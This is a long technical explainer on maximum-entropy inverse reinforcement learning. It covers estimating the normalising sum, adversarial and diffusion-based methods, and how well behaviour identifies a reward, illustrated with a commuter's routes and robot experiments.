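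Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, given the states in which the agent took them. The min-max form instead minimises

V(s₁) − θ · f̃

where V(s₁) is the soft value of the starting state. This is the gap between the best achievable total of reward and causal entropy (the "max") and the average score of the demonstrations, and the fitting procedure makes it as small as possible (the "min"). Its gradient is zero when the model's feature averages match those in the record, so this is the form that solves the causal-entropy problem.

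For each trajectory, the two losses are related by

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(s₁) − θ · f(τ) + Σ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)])

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each next state was than the agent could have expected. It averages zero over unlimited data, but usually not over a small sample such as ten rounds of a gamble.

Suppose the agent takes the safe action seven times and gambles three times. Maximum likelihood gives a weight on points of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, regardless of how the gambles turn out. The min-max form has to match the average winnings. If the agent wins one gamble and loses two, the average is 0.3 points and the fitted weight is −0.85, as if the agent disliked points. If it wins two and loses one, the average is 1.1, which no policy can achieve in expectation, so the weight rises without limit.

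Maximum likelihood has a different problem, which appears when the agent still has choices to make after the chance event. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example. An agent can go straight to room Y or take a door that leads to room X or room Y with equal chance. Each room has a button with an unknown reward, and not pressing it pays nothing. In the only demonstration, the agent takes the random door, arrives in Y and presses the button. The table splits the loss for three guesses about the rewards:

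| Reward in X | Reward in Y | Min-max loss | Luck | Maximum-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The maximum-likelihood loss is higher at the middle guess than at either of the other two. Since the middle guess is halfway between them, this loss is not convex, and a downhill search may not find the best weights. The min-max loss is always convex in the reward, and here it is lowest at the middle guess.

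Min-max fitting is convex, but the tradeoff is that luck adds noise to the estimate. The 1/n rate still holds, but an "effective dimension" replaces the number of weights in the bound, and it can be much larger when outcomes vary a lot. For the ±4 gamble with a true weight of 1, it is about 23 instead of 1, so min-max fitting would need roughly 23 times as many rounds as maximum likelihood to estimate the weight equally well.

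If outcomes are certain, the choice between the min-max form and maximum likelihood makes no difference. With random outcomes, a linear reward and plenty of demonstrations, the min-max form is the better default because its optimum can be found reliably and luck in the outcomes largely averages out. With few demonstrations and large stakes, maximum likelihood is better if the analyst starts the search from several points, including the min-max solution where one exists, and keeps the best result. A neural-network reward removes most of the min-max form's advantage because its loss is no longer convex in the network's parameters.

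Another option is to reduce the effect of chance on the feature averages. In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues suggested fitting the model, running the resulting policy in the known dynamics to get better averages, and fitting again. They noted that the likelihood behind this procedure is also non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether, when outcomes are random, any method can be both practical to compute and as data-efficient as possible.

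## Estimating the normalising sum from samples

Computing Z exactly requires a list of states and a known rule for what each action does. A robot pouring almonds from one cup into another has neither, because its joint angles are continuous and nobody has a formula for how the almonds will fall. An analyst can still estimate Z from a record of the robot's attempts.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a sampler, such as a rough controller for the robot, produces each trajectory τ with a known probability q(τ). Multiplying and dividing every term of Z by q(τ) turns the sum into an average over the sampler's trajectories:

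Z = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)) = Σ q(τ) × exp(θ · f(τ)) / q(τ) = E_q[exp(θ · f(τ)) / q(τ)]

The ratio inside the average is the trajectory's importance weight, w(τ). The average of w(τ) over a batch of samples estimates Z, and Σ w(τ) f(τ) / Σ w(τ) estimates the expected features used in the gradient. If a sampler picks each of the commuter's three routes with probability ⅓, and each minute of travel lowers the reward by 0.5 points, the importance weights are 0.0202, 0.0074 and 0.0027. Their average is 0.0101, which equals Z.

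An analyst can run the sampler without knowing the dynamics. When outcomes are random, the same transition probabilities appear in the model's probability for a trajectory and in the sampler's, so they cancel. However, the model is then the 2008 approximation, which treats luck as if the agent had chosen it. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that running the causal-entropy policy in the environment gives exact samples for the causal-entropy model, but finding that policy requires solving a planning problem for every reward the analyst tries.

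The relative variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with trajectory length. Suppose the importance weights are scaled to average 1, and each step contributes an independent factor that also averages 1. If the square of each factor averages 1.1, the square of the weight of a T-step trajectory averages 1.1ᵀ, and the relative variance of an estimate from n samples is (1.1ᵀ − 1)/n.

| Steps | Average squared importance weight | Samples needed for a 10% standard error |
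|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 160 |
| 50 | 117 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| 200 | 190 million | 19 billion |

At 100 steps, 100,000 sampled trajectories are worth about seven drawn from the model itself.

Even a reasonable sampler can give a figure of 1.1 per step. This happens, for example, when the model takes one of two actions 66% of the time and the sampler takes each half the time. Over 100 steps, the model takes its favoured action about 66 times, but the sampler takes that action at least that often in only about one trajectory in 1,000. A trajectory with an even split has an importance weight of 0.005, compared with an average of 1. A small batch will usually miss the trajectories that make up most of Z, so the estimate will be far too low.

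### Guided cost learning

If q(τ) were proportional to exp(θ · f(τ)), every importance weight would equal Z and one sample would be enough. But that sampler isn't available at the start, because it depends on the reward being learned. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore improves the sampler and the reward together. It uses a cost c(τ), the negative of the score, so the model is P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z.

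The algorithm starts with a controller that either explores at random or roughly follows the average demonstration. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the controller on the robot and add the new trajectories to a pool of earlier ones.
2. Adjust the cost function to lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the pool's trajectories, in proportion to their importance weights.
3. Fit a linear model of the dynamics around the newest trajectories.
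4. Use that model to move the controller towards a lower value of E_q[c(τ)] − H(q), the expected cost minus the entropy.

The last quantity is smallest when q(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, so minimising it moves the sampler towards the ideal one for the current cost. Step 4 also limits how far the controller changes at once, because the linear model is accurate only near the data and the early costs are poor. The controller takes one step per round, so the program never solves a whole planning problem for a cost it is about to replace.

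Finn and colleagues found that with small batches they also had to add demonstrations to the pool of samples, or the fit could diverge. For example, suppose the commuter takes the 10-minute route and the sampler tries only the other two, half the time each. The estimate of Z then omits the 10-minute route, so that route gets a "probability" of 2 at a weight of −0.5 per minute, and 54 at −2. The fit appears to improve without limit as the weight falls.

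The researchers tested the algorithm on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 20 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. With a hand-written cost function, it moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, it had to pour 15 almonds into a cup that it could locate only by camera. The researchers measured success by the share of almonds that landed in the cup. The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also estimates Z from samples but does not adapt the sampler.

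| Task and form of cost | Fixed sampler | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple quadratic | 0% | 0% | – |

Both methods used roughly 100 to 150 sampled trajectories per fit, so adapting the sampler made a large difference. The last column matters most to anyone who wants the cost itself. On the pouring task, the learned cost could guide the controller trained alongside it, but a new controller trained on that cost alone usually failed. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. They also built in some knowledge of the tasks by penalising costs that rise during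 a demonstration, which is reasonable for reaching a target but would be wrong for many other activities.

A sampler can also miss a whole kind of behaviour. Suppose it never produces the commuter's 12-minute route, and the pool contains no demonstrations of it either. To match the observed average of 11.2 minutes, the model must give the 14-minute route a probability of 0.3, and the fitted weight per minute becomes −0.21 instead of −0.32. The estimate of Z can still look stable, because the missing route never appears in the samples. The entropy term in step 4 helps prevent this. When Finn and colleagues removed that term in a simple simulation with a known answer, the sampler's trajectories had about the right average but no variation. Two useful checks are comparing samplers with different starting points and looking for demonstrations of a kind that the sampler never produces.

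### The link to generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks produce realistic images and other data. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a given sample is real. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proves that guided cost learning is a special case of these networks.

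Let p(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces τ, and q(τ) the probability that the generator does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, its expected log loss from trajectory τ is proportional to

−p(τ) log D(τ) − q(τ) log(1 − D(τ))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(τ) to zero gives −p/D + q/(1 − D) = 0, so the best discriminator is

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

An ordinary discriminator has to learn this ratio from scratch. If the program can calculate q(τ), only p(τ) is unknown, and the energy-based model can take its place:

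D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ)) / Z] / [exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ)]

This discriminator is optimal when exp(−c(τ)) / Z equals p(τ), whatever the generator does, and maximum likelihood has the same optimum. For the commuter, who takes the three routes 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, a generator that picks routes at random gives D values of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.23. If the generator shifts to 80%, 10% and 10%, the D values become 0.38, 0.80 and 0.50. An ordinary discriminator would have to learn the new values, but this one produces both sets from the same costs. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest that this independence from the generator could make training considerably more stable.

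The equivalence also covers the rest of the algorithm. If Z is a free parameter, the value that minimises the discriminator's loss is

Z = E_μ[exp(−c(τ)) / (½ exp(−c(τ)) / Z + ½ q(τ))]

where μ is an equal mixture of demonstrations and generated trajectories. This is an importance-sampling estimate with the demonstrations already in the pool. With that Z, the discriminator's gradient with respect to the cost parameters equals the maximum-entropy gradient. One common form of the generator's loss is E_q[log(1 − D) − log D], and substituting the formula for D gives

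E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

The first two terms are the expected cost minus the entropy, as in step 4 of guided cost learning, and the third is constant while the generator trains.

The generator's loss penalises producing trajectories to which the model assigns low probability more than it penalises leaving out probable ones. A generator too simple to represent every kind of behaviour therefore concentrates on some of them. This is often an advantage in imitation, where it is better for a robot to pass an obstacle on the left or the right than to average the two. However, the omissions cause errors when estimating Z.

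### Imitation without a usable reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a program that only has to imitate should learn a reward at all. Their argument uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Expected total reward is Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a). If the reward can be any function of state and action, each state-action pair is its own feature, and matching all the features means matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Only one policy has that occupancy measure, so unrestricted inverse reinforcement learning followed by planning would return the demonstrator's policy, with the reward only an intermediate step.

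With finite data, exact matching would mean that the policy could never visit a state or take an action missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon instead minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which they estimate with a discriminator. Their algorithm runs the current policy, trains the discriminator to distinguish the policy's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's, and updates the policy slightly to favour actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. It needs no model of the dynamics and never computes Z.

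They tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a three-dimensional walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while direct copying of actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Direct copying did better than the algorithm on a simple reaching task. The algorithm needed few demonstrations but about as much practice in the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

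Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator no longer provides a usable reward. If the learner takes the three routes as often as the commuter does, 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every route. Each route then earns the same reward, although the commuter prefers the faster ones. Before that point, the discriminator's output depends on the learner's current mistakes as well as on the demonstrator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues explain that the cost stays implicit in the discriminator because the method does not use the generator's probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a later variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which adds structure to the discriminator to extract a reward.

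This dependence on the learner also makes training unstable. If the learner drops the 14-minute route, an up-to-date discriminator attributes all such trips to the commuter, so that route earns the highest reward and the learner may return to it too often. Performance can then keep swinging instead of settling. Ho and Ermon limit the size of each policy step so that noise in the estimated gradient cannot change the policy too much. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* also limits changes to the reward, and uses no adversarial discriminator. Its learner scored 5,955 on a simulated humanoid. The next best method scored 381 points lower, and most of the others scored below 1,000.

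### Planning inside every update

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, object that planning afresh for every reward replaces the fairly easy problem of imitating someone with the harder one of repeatedly finding the best policy from scratch. They prove that in the worst case the number of interactions with the environment grows at least in proportion to Aᵀ, where A is the number of actions and T is the horizon.

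*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent turns left or right at each step and the demonstrator always turns left. The fitting procedure can place a reward of +1 at the end of some other path, where there are no data. To find it, the learner has to search the whole tree of paths, which has about a billion endings after 30 steps.

Swamy and colleagues propose starting the learner from states that the demonstrator visited. One of their algorithms works backwards. It places the learner in the demonstrator's states at the last step and trains a policy for that step. It then places the learner one step earlier and trains a policy for that step, with the later policy fixed, and so on to the beginning. The learner never has to discover how to reach the useful states. For each step's policy, the number of interactions needed is at most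 proportional to

T³A² / ε²

apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the permitted training error. Doubling the horizon multiplies this by eight, whereas it squares Aᵀ.

The comparison is less favourable if the learner's final performance has to stay the same. An early mistake can take the learner into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has had no practice, so its total reward can fall short of the demonstrator's by as much as εT². The traditional approach has an error proportional to T. To keep the shortfall fixed, ε must shrink as 1/T², so the bound for each policy grows as T⁷. That is still polynomial, but far too large to be useful at the 1,000 steps of some of their tests.

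The practical method, FILTER, mixes demonstrated starting states with ordinary ones. With 25 demonstrations per task, it learned faster than a strong adversarial baseline on four of five simulated tasks. In the walking tasks, it worked best to start from demonstrated states half the time. In two large mazes, where exploration is harder, it was better to always start from them.

The restarts require putting the learner in any chosen state, which a simulator can allow but a physical robot usually can't. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead adds the demonstrator's recorded transitions to the learner's own practice data. Learning a model of the dynamics and training partly inside it can also reduce the practice needed. On three simulated walking tasks, the method in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*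 (2025) reached its best performance after 60,000 to 120,000 interactions, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for a method without such a model.

Restarts reduce the computation needed for imitation, but they may leave a bad reward uncorrected. A learner that stays near the demonstrator's path never finds the spurious +1 elsewhere in the tree, so the fitting procedure gets no signal to remove it. This doesn't affect the imitator, but optimising the same reward later with a different planner could lead straight to the +1.

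### Energy functions from diffusion models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid Z by using diffusion models. A diffusion policy starts with a random action and removes the noise in small steps. To train it, researchers add noise to demonstrated actions and fit a network that predicts the noise. This teaches the network what small change would make an action more probable, i.e. the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the action.

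For an agent who follows the soft-value rule, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The soft value V(s), which holds the normalising sum, does not depend on the action, so differentiating removes it:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

The denoising network thus contains information about the agent's action values, and nobody has to estimate Z to get it.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, build a method called EnergyFlow on this identity. A freely trained network can learn directions that are not the gradient of any function, which would imply circular preferences among actions. EnergyFlow learns a single energy for each action in each state and removes noise by moving downhill on it. The table gives its average success on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, with five tasks in each:

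| Method | RoboMimic | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyFlow | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| IQ-Learn (learns action values directly) | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| NEAR (learns an energy, then a policy) | 66.5% | 63.6% |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | 22.4% | 22.0% |

Implicit behavioural cloning also learns an energy, by comparing each demonstrated action with sampled alternatives. It failed completely on the two hardest RoboMimic tasks. EnergyFlow's advantage over an ordinary diffusion policy was small on average but larger on the hardest task, hanging a tool, where it succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the diffusion policy.

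These figures measure imitation, so Ji and colleagues also tested the energy as a reward by using it to train new learners on two of the tasks. The raw energy gave poor results because learners could score well by staying in states common in the demonstrations, and they stopped making progress early. Subtracting the average energy of random actions in the same state fixed this, and the learners became nearly as successful as those trained on a detailed reward written for the task. Adding the true task-completion signal helped further, so the learned reward did not contain everything the task required.

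The correction was necessary because the gradient identifies Q(s, a) only up to an unknown number for each state. It shows which of two actions the demonstrator prefers in a state, but not whether one state is better than another. Q(s, a) also includes the value of everything that follows. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, try to recover the immediate reward. They first fit action values whose gradients match a diffusion policy, and estimate the soft values from them. They then infer a correction for each state, and finally compute

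r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Each stage runs once, on recorded data, without alternating between reward and policy. On tests that included mazes, kitchen tasks and a robot hand turning a pen, the method was mostly two to three times faster than the fastest alternative and recovered rewards of equal or better quality. The reward still depends on the correction for each state, which cannot be determined from the action gradients.

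Diffusion models can also generate whole trajectories. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples from a distribution proportional to q(τ) exp(−E(τ)), where q is a trained trajectory model and E is an energy that includes the negative of the predicted return. The gradient of E guides the denoising, so Z is again unnecessary. The program generates several candidate plans, picks the one with the best predicted return and carries out its first action. It plans with a known energy, but a similar sampler could supply varied trajectories for fitting an unknown energy.

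Using a diffusion policy with importance sampling is harder, because the weights require q(τ). *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that many sequences of denoising steps can end in the same action, so calculating the action's probability means adding up the probabilities of all those sequences, which is generally impractical. The paper instead treats each denoising step as a decision with its own reward and an easily calculated probability.

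### Inferring goals instead of rewards

Restricting the possible rewards can make Z easier to handle. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, assume that the demonstrator is trying to reach some goal state g. The probability of each goal is then

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) exp(score of τ under g) / Z(g)

Each goal g has its own normalising sum, Z(g), which is larger if the goal is easy to reach. Suppose two goals are equally common and a demonstration scores 2 under each, but log Z(g) is 1.5 for the easy goal and 0.5 for the hard one. The odds then favour the hard goal by 2.7 to 1, because people heading for the easy one would usually score better. Ignoring Z(g) would make the two goals seem equally likely. Wantlin and colleagues prove that one earlier family of methods misidentifies the demonstrator's policy for this reason.

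Their agent practises without demonstrations. It picks goals in places it has seldom visited, tries to reach them, and trains a network to predict the goal from the resulting trajectory. Because the network learns from what the agent does when pursuing each goal, it accounts for how hard the goals are without computing Z(g). After practising, the agent can imitate a single demonstration with no further training, and it did so better than earlier methods of this kind on a standard set of simulated control tasks. The method is restricted to goals, so it excludes people who care about how they get somewhere as well as where they end up. In principle, any reward can be expressed as a goal if the state records enough of the past, but Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that such a state may be hard to design.

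## Checking which rewards the behaviour can tell apart

Extracting action values from a diffusion policy left one number unknown for every state, and more data would not determine it. Suppose an analyst has unlimited demonstrations, knows the dynamics and the discount, and correctly assumes that the agent follows a causal-entropy policy. The analyst then knows the exact probability of every action in every state, but many different rewards produce those probabilities. The all-zero reward is usually no longer one of them, because it would make every route equally likely.

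*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the problem by counting. With 10,000 states and four actions, a reward consists of 40,000 numbers. The policy gives only 30,000 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 10,000 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

### Two changes that leave behaviour the same

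*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards have the same maximum-causal-entropy policy if and only if potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other.

Potential shaping adds to each step's reward the discounted change in some function Φ of the state:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

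Without discounting, this is like giving the commuter a bonus for reaching the roundabout and taking it back when the commuter leaves. The additions cancel over a whole trajectory, except for −Φ at the starting state. The total reward of every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to act differently.

Redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a drawbridge is up one day in ten. A reward of −10 when it is up and 0 when it is down averages −1, so the behaviour is the same as with a reward of −1 every day. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, and shaping is the only remaining way to change the reward without changing the behaviour.

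### A reward made from the habit itself

Cao and colleagues give a formula that builds a fitting reward from any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. At temperature T, it is

r(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

This reward has π as its causal-entropy policy and v as its soft value. To check this, suppose that v is the soft value. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted average of v at the next state, which cancels the last term of the formula:

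Q(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + v(s)

The soft value is then T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T), which equals v(s), as supposed, because the action probabilities add up to one. Kang shows that the recursion has only one solution when the discount is below 1, so no other soft value is possible.

The choice of v is completely free, so the policy alone does not show how good it is to be in one state compared with another. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives

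r(s, a) = T log π(a | s)

The logarithm of the observed action probabilities is therefore a reward that reproduces the behaviour exactly. If a driver turns left at a junction 90% of the time, the left turn gets a reward of log 0.9 = −0.11 and the right turn gets log 0.1 = −2.30. These rewards don't explain why the driver usually turns left, because they only encode how often the driver makes each turn.

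Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a reward of this form is equivalent to copying the agent's actions directly, even with a finite record. A flexible reward model can represent this reward and many others with the same likelihood. We cannot tell them apart by testing predictions on more trips from the same environment.

### Closing a road

The difference can matter when the environment changes. The commuter's small road network can serve as an example again, with a weight of −0.5 per minute, a temperature of 1 and no discounting. It now includes an industrial estate that the commuter never passes, but where other people with the same preferences start their trips. The only road from there to work takes 20 minutes.

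| Road | Minutes | Travel-time reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to roundabout | 4 | −2 | −0.09 |
| Home to work, direct | 14 | −7 | −2.41 |
| Roundabout to work, short road | 6 | −3 | −0.31 |
| Roundabout to work, long road | 8 | −4 | −1.31 |
| Industrial estate to work | 20 | −10 | 0 |

Drivers leaving the estate have no alternative to the last road, so they take it with probability 1. Its log-policy reward is therefore log 1 = 0, and would still be zero if the road took five hours.

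The commuter's three trips score −5, −6 and −7 under the travel-time reward and −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 under the log-policy reward. The two scores differ by 4.59 for every trip, so both rewards give the three trips probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

If the 6-minute road is closed, two routes remain, and both rewards give the 12-minute route a probability of 73% and the direct road 27%. The closure causes no disagreement between the rewards because their scores for each remaining trip still differ by the same 4.59.

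Suppose instead that roadworks close the roundabout, and the police divert everyone on the 4-minute road through the industrial estate. A trip that way now takes 24 minutes. Under the travel-time reward, the commuter takes the direct road 99% of the time and the average trip lasts 14.1 minutes. A planner using the log-policy reward would send the commuter through the estate on 91% of trips, for an average of 23.1 minutes. The log-policy reward for the 4-minute road combined a penalty for driving time with the advantage of arriving at the roundabout, and it still includes that advantage even though the road no longer leads there.

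### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless if the dynamics and the discount stay the same. Every reward that fits a causal-entropy policy then ranks all possible policies in the same order, so the best policy under the learned reward is also best under the true one. If an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour shows which policies are best but, except in trivial environments, not how the others rank. The frequency of the commuter's occasional slow trips shows how much worse the slow roads are.

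The guarantee no longer holds if the dynamics change at all. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one reward loses little when the other is true. In the original environment, all the fitting rewards are at distance 0 from one another. After any change in the dynamics, some of them are at distance 1. Any change in the discount has the same effect, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

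A slight change in how often the drawbridge is up can have a large effect on the average reward. A reward of −1,000 when the bridge is up and +110 when it is down also averages −1, so it fits the behaviour as well as the more sensible rewards. If the bridge is up on 11% of days instead of 10%, the average falls to −12.1. This is a worst case, and an analyst who can rule out such extreme rewards is less exposed to it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also point out that their strongest result of this kind relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

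Even the guarantee for an unchanged environment requires exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers agents that weight a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1 + kt), which matches human behaviour better than exponential discounting does. Such agents can change their minds. Suppose a gym membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16 points one step later, and the benefit, worth 30 points, arrives a step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 point at the start, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 point, so the agent goes home. The paper proves that the behaviour of agents with non-exponential discounting generally does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the best policy.

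### Weak preferences and careless choices

Like the trajectory formula, the causal-entropy policy depends on the reward only through its ratio to the temperature. Two commuters with the same record of trips may therefore have different rewards. Suppose the first has a weight of −1 per minute and a temperature of 2, and the second has a weight of −0.5 and a temperature of 1. The first cares more about time but chooses less carefully. Although their past trips look the same, if a navigation app lowered both their temperatures to 0.5, the first would take the fastest route 98% of the time and the second 87%.

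The commuter may also seem careless because, as in Rust's bus-engine model, they are responding to considerations that the analyst cannot see. Kang proved that the two models are equivalent, so the analyst cannot tell from the demonstrations which is right.

Assuming the wrong temperature matters little for one person in one environment. Skalse and Abate show that it multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, which does not change the ranking of policies. It matters more when an analyst compares people or adds up their rewards. If the routes also have tolls, the analyst can infer from the record how many pounds each commuter would pay to save a minute, but not whether a minute matters more to one commuter than to the other.

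### Fixing a reference point

Economists have long dealt with the free number in each state by assuming the reward of one action there, called the "anchor". The observed probabilities then determine the rewards of all the other actions. Kang traces this approach to a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar.

This identifies the true reward only if the assumed values are correct. Suppose the analyst sets the rewards for the direct road, the 8-minute road and the road from the estate to zero. The other two roads then get a reward of 1 each, and the fit is again perfect. But under this reward, the commuter would drive through the estate 73% of the time after the diversion. With the correct values of −7, −4 and −10 for the first three roads, the other two would have come out at exactly −2 and −3.

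Other rules pick out a single reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) starts from the log-policy reward and fixes its average in each state, for instance by making the rewards of all actions add up to zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion. These conventions make estimates comparable but add no information about what the agent wants.

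### Observing different conditions

Watching the agent under different conditions can provide new information. On ordinary days, the commuter's log odds of taking the 4-minute road instead of the direct one are 2.31, but during the diversion they are −5. The two roads' own rewards have not changed, so the drop of 7.31 measures how much better it is to be at the roundabout than at the estate, a difference that the log-policy reward got wrong.

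Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different dynamics or discounts. Subtracting one agent's log probabilities from the other's removes the reward and leaves only the two sets of soft values as unknowns. With 10,000 states and four actions, there are 40,000 equations in 20,000 unknowns. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which does not affect behaviour. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both agents. An analyst who sees only one environment cannot make this check, because some reward always fits.

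The method fails if the two environments have the same ambiguity. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens when shaping the reward differently in each environment can give identical results. If the environments are merely similar, the equations have a solution, but small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

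A large difference can also make estimation harder. During the diversion, the commuter takes the 4-minute road only about once in 150 trips, so estimating the log odds to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 15,000 trips. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore sets a more realistic target, a reward whose best policy loses at most ε under the true reward for every set of dynamics of interest.

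The assumption of a shared reward is weak for human behaviour because two people rarely want exactly the same things. Analysts also seldom know a person's discount factor. Observing one person before and after a road closure is more promising, as long as the closure does not also change what the person wants.

### Restricting the form of the reward

An analyst with data from only one environment can assume that the reward has a simple form, for example that it stays the same over time while the agent works towards a known deadline. Behaviour changes as the deadline approaches because fewer future rewards remain, and these changes carry information about the soft values. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant. In one of their examples, with three states, a horizon of seven steps is enough.

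Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to change over time, but look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes with a reasonable amount of computation. They also look for the reward that needs the fewest features, a harder problem, which they solve approximately. The methods gave accurate rewards in small simulated grids, but the true rewards there had the assumed simplicity, which people's preferences may lack.

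Another option is to let the reward depend only on the current state. Such a reward can still capture travel time in a road model whose states are road segments, but it cannot represent a dislike of effort that depends on the action. Cao and colleagues show that most policies cannot be explained by such a reward, so an analyst can partly test the assumption by checking whether the observed policy can be.

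### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this restriction to separate the reward from the shaping. Their discriminator is like the energy-based one described earlier, but it judges single steps instead of whole trajectories:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π is the learner's policy. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is ½ everywhere, so exp(f) = π(a | s) and f is the log-policy reward. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

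f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward, and h absorbs the shaping. When outcomes are certain and the true reward depends only on the state, a causal-entropy policy at temperature 1 satisfies

log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Setting g = r and h = V therefore gives the correct f. Fu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the dynamics, this is the only solution apart from added constants.

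The researchers tested the method by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In a small random environment with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and performed perfectly after the dynamics changed. A version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward, and its new policy was only slightly better than random. In a maze where they moved a wall, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal. The other methods encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

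The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot. After learning the reward from a healthy robot, the researchers disabled and shrank two of its front legs, so it had to find a new way to move. The table gives average scores over five runs:

| What the researchers transferred | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from the adversarial method | 130.3 |
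| State-only reward from a method that judges whole trajectories | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the healthy robot | −58.8 |

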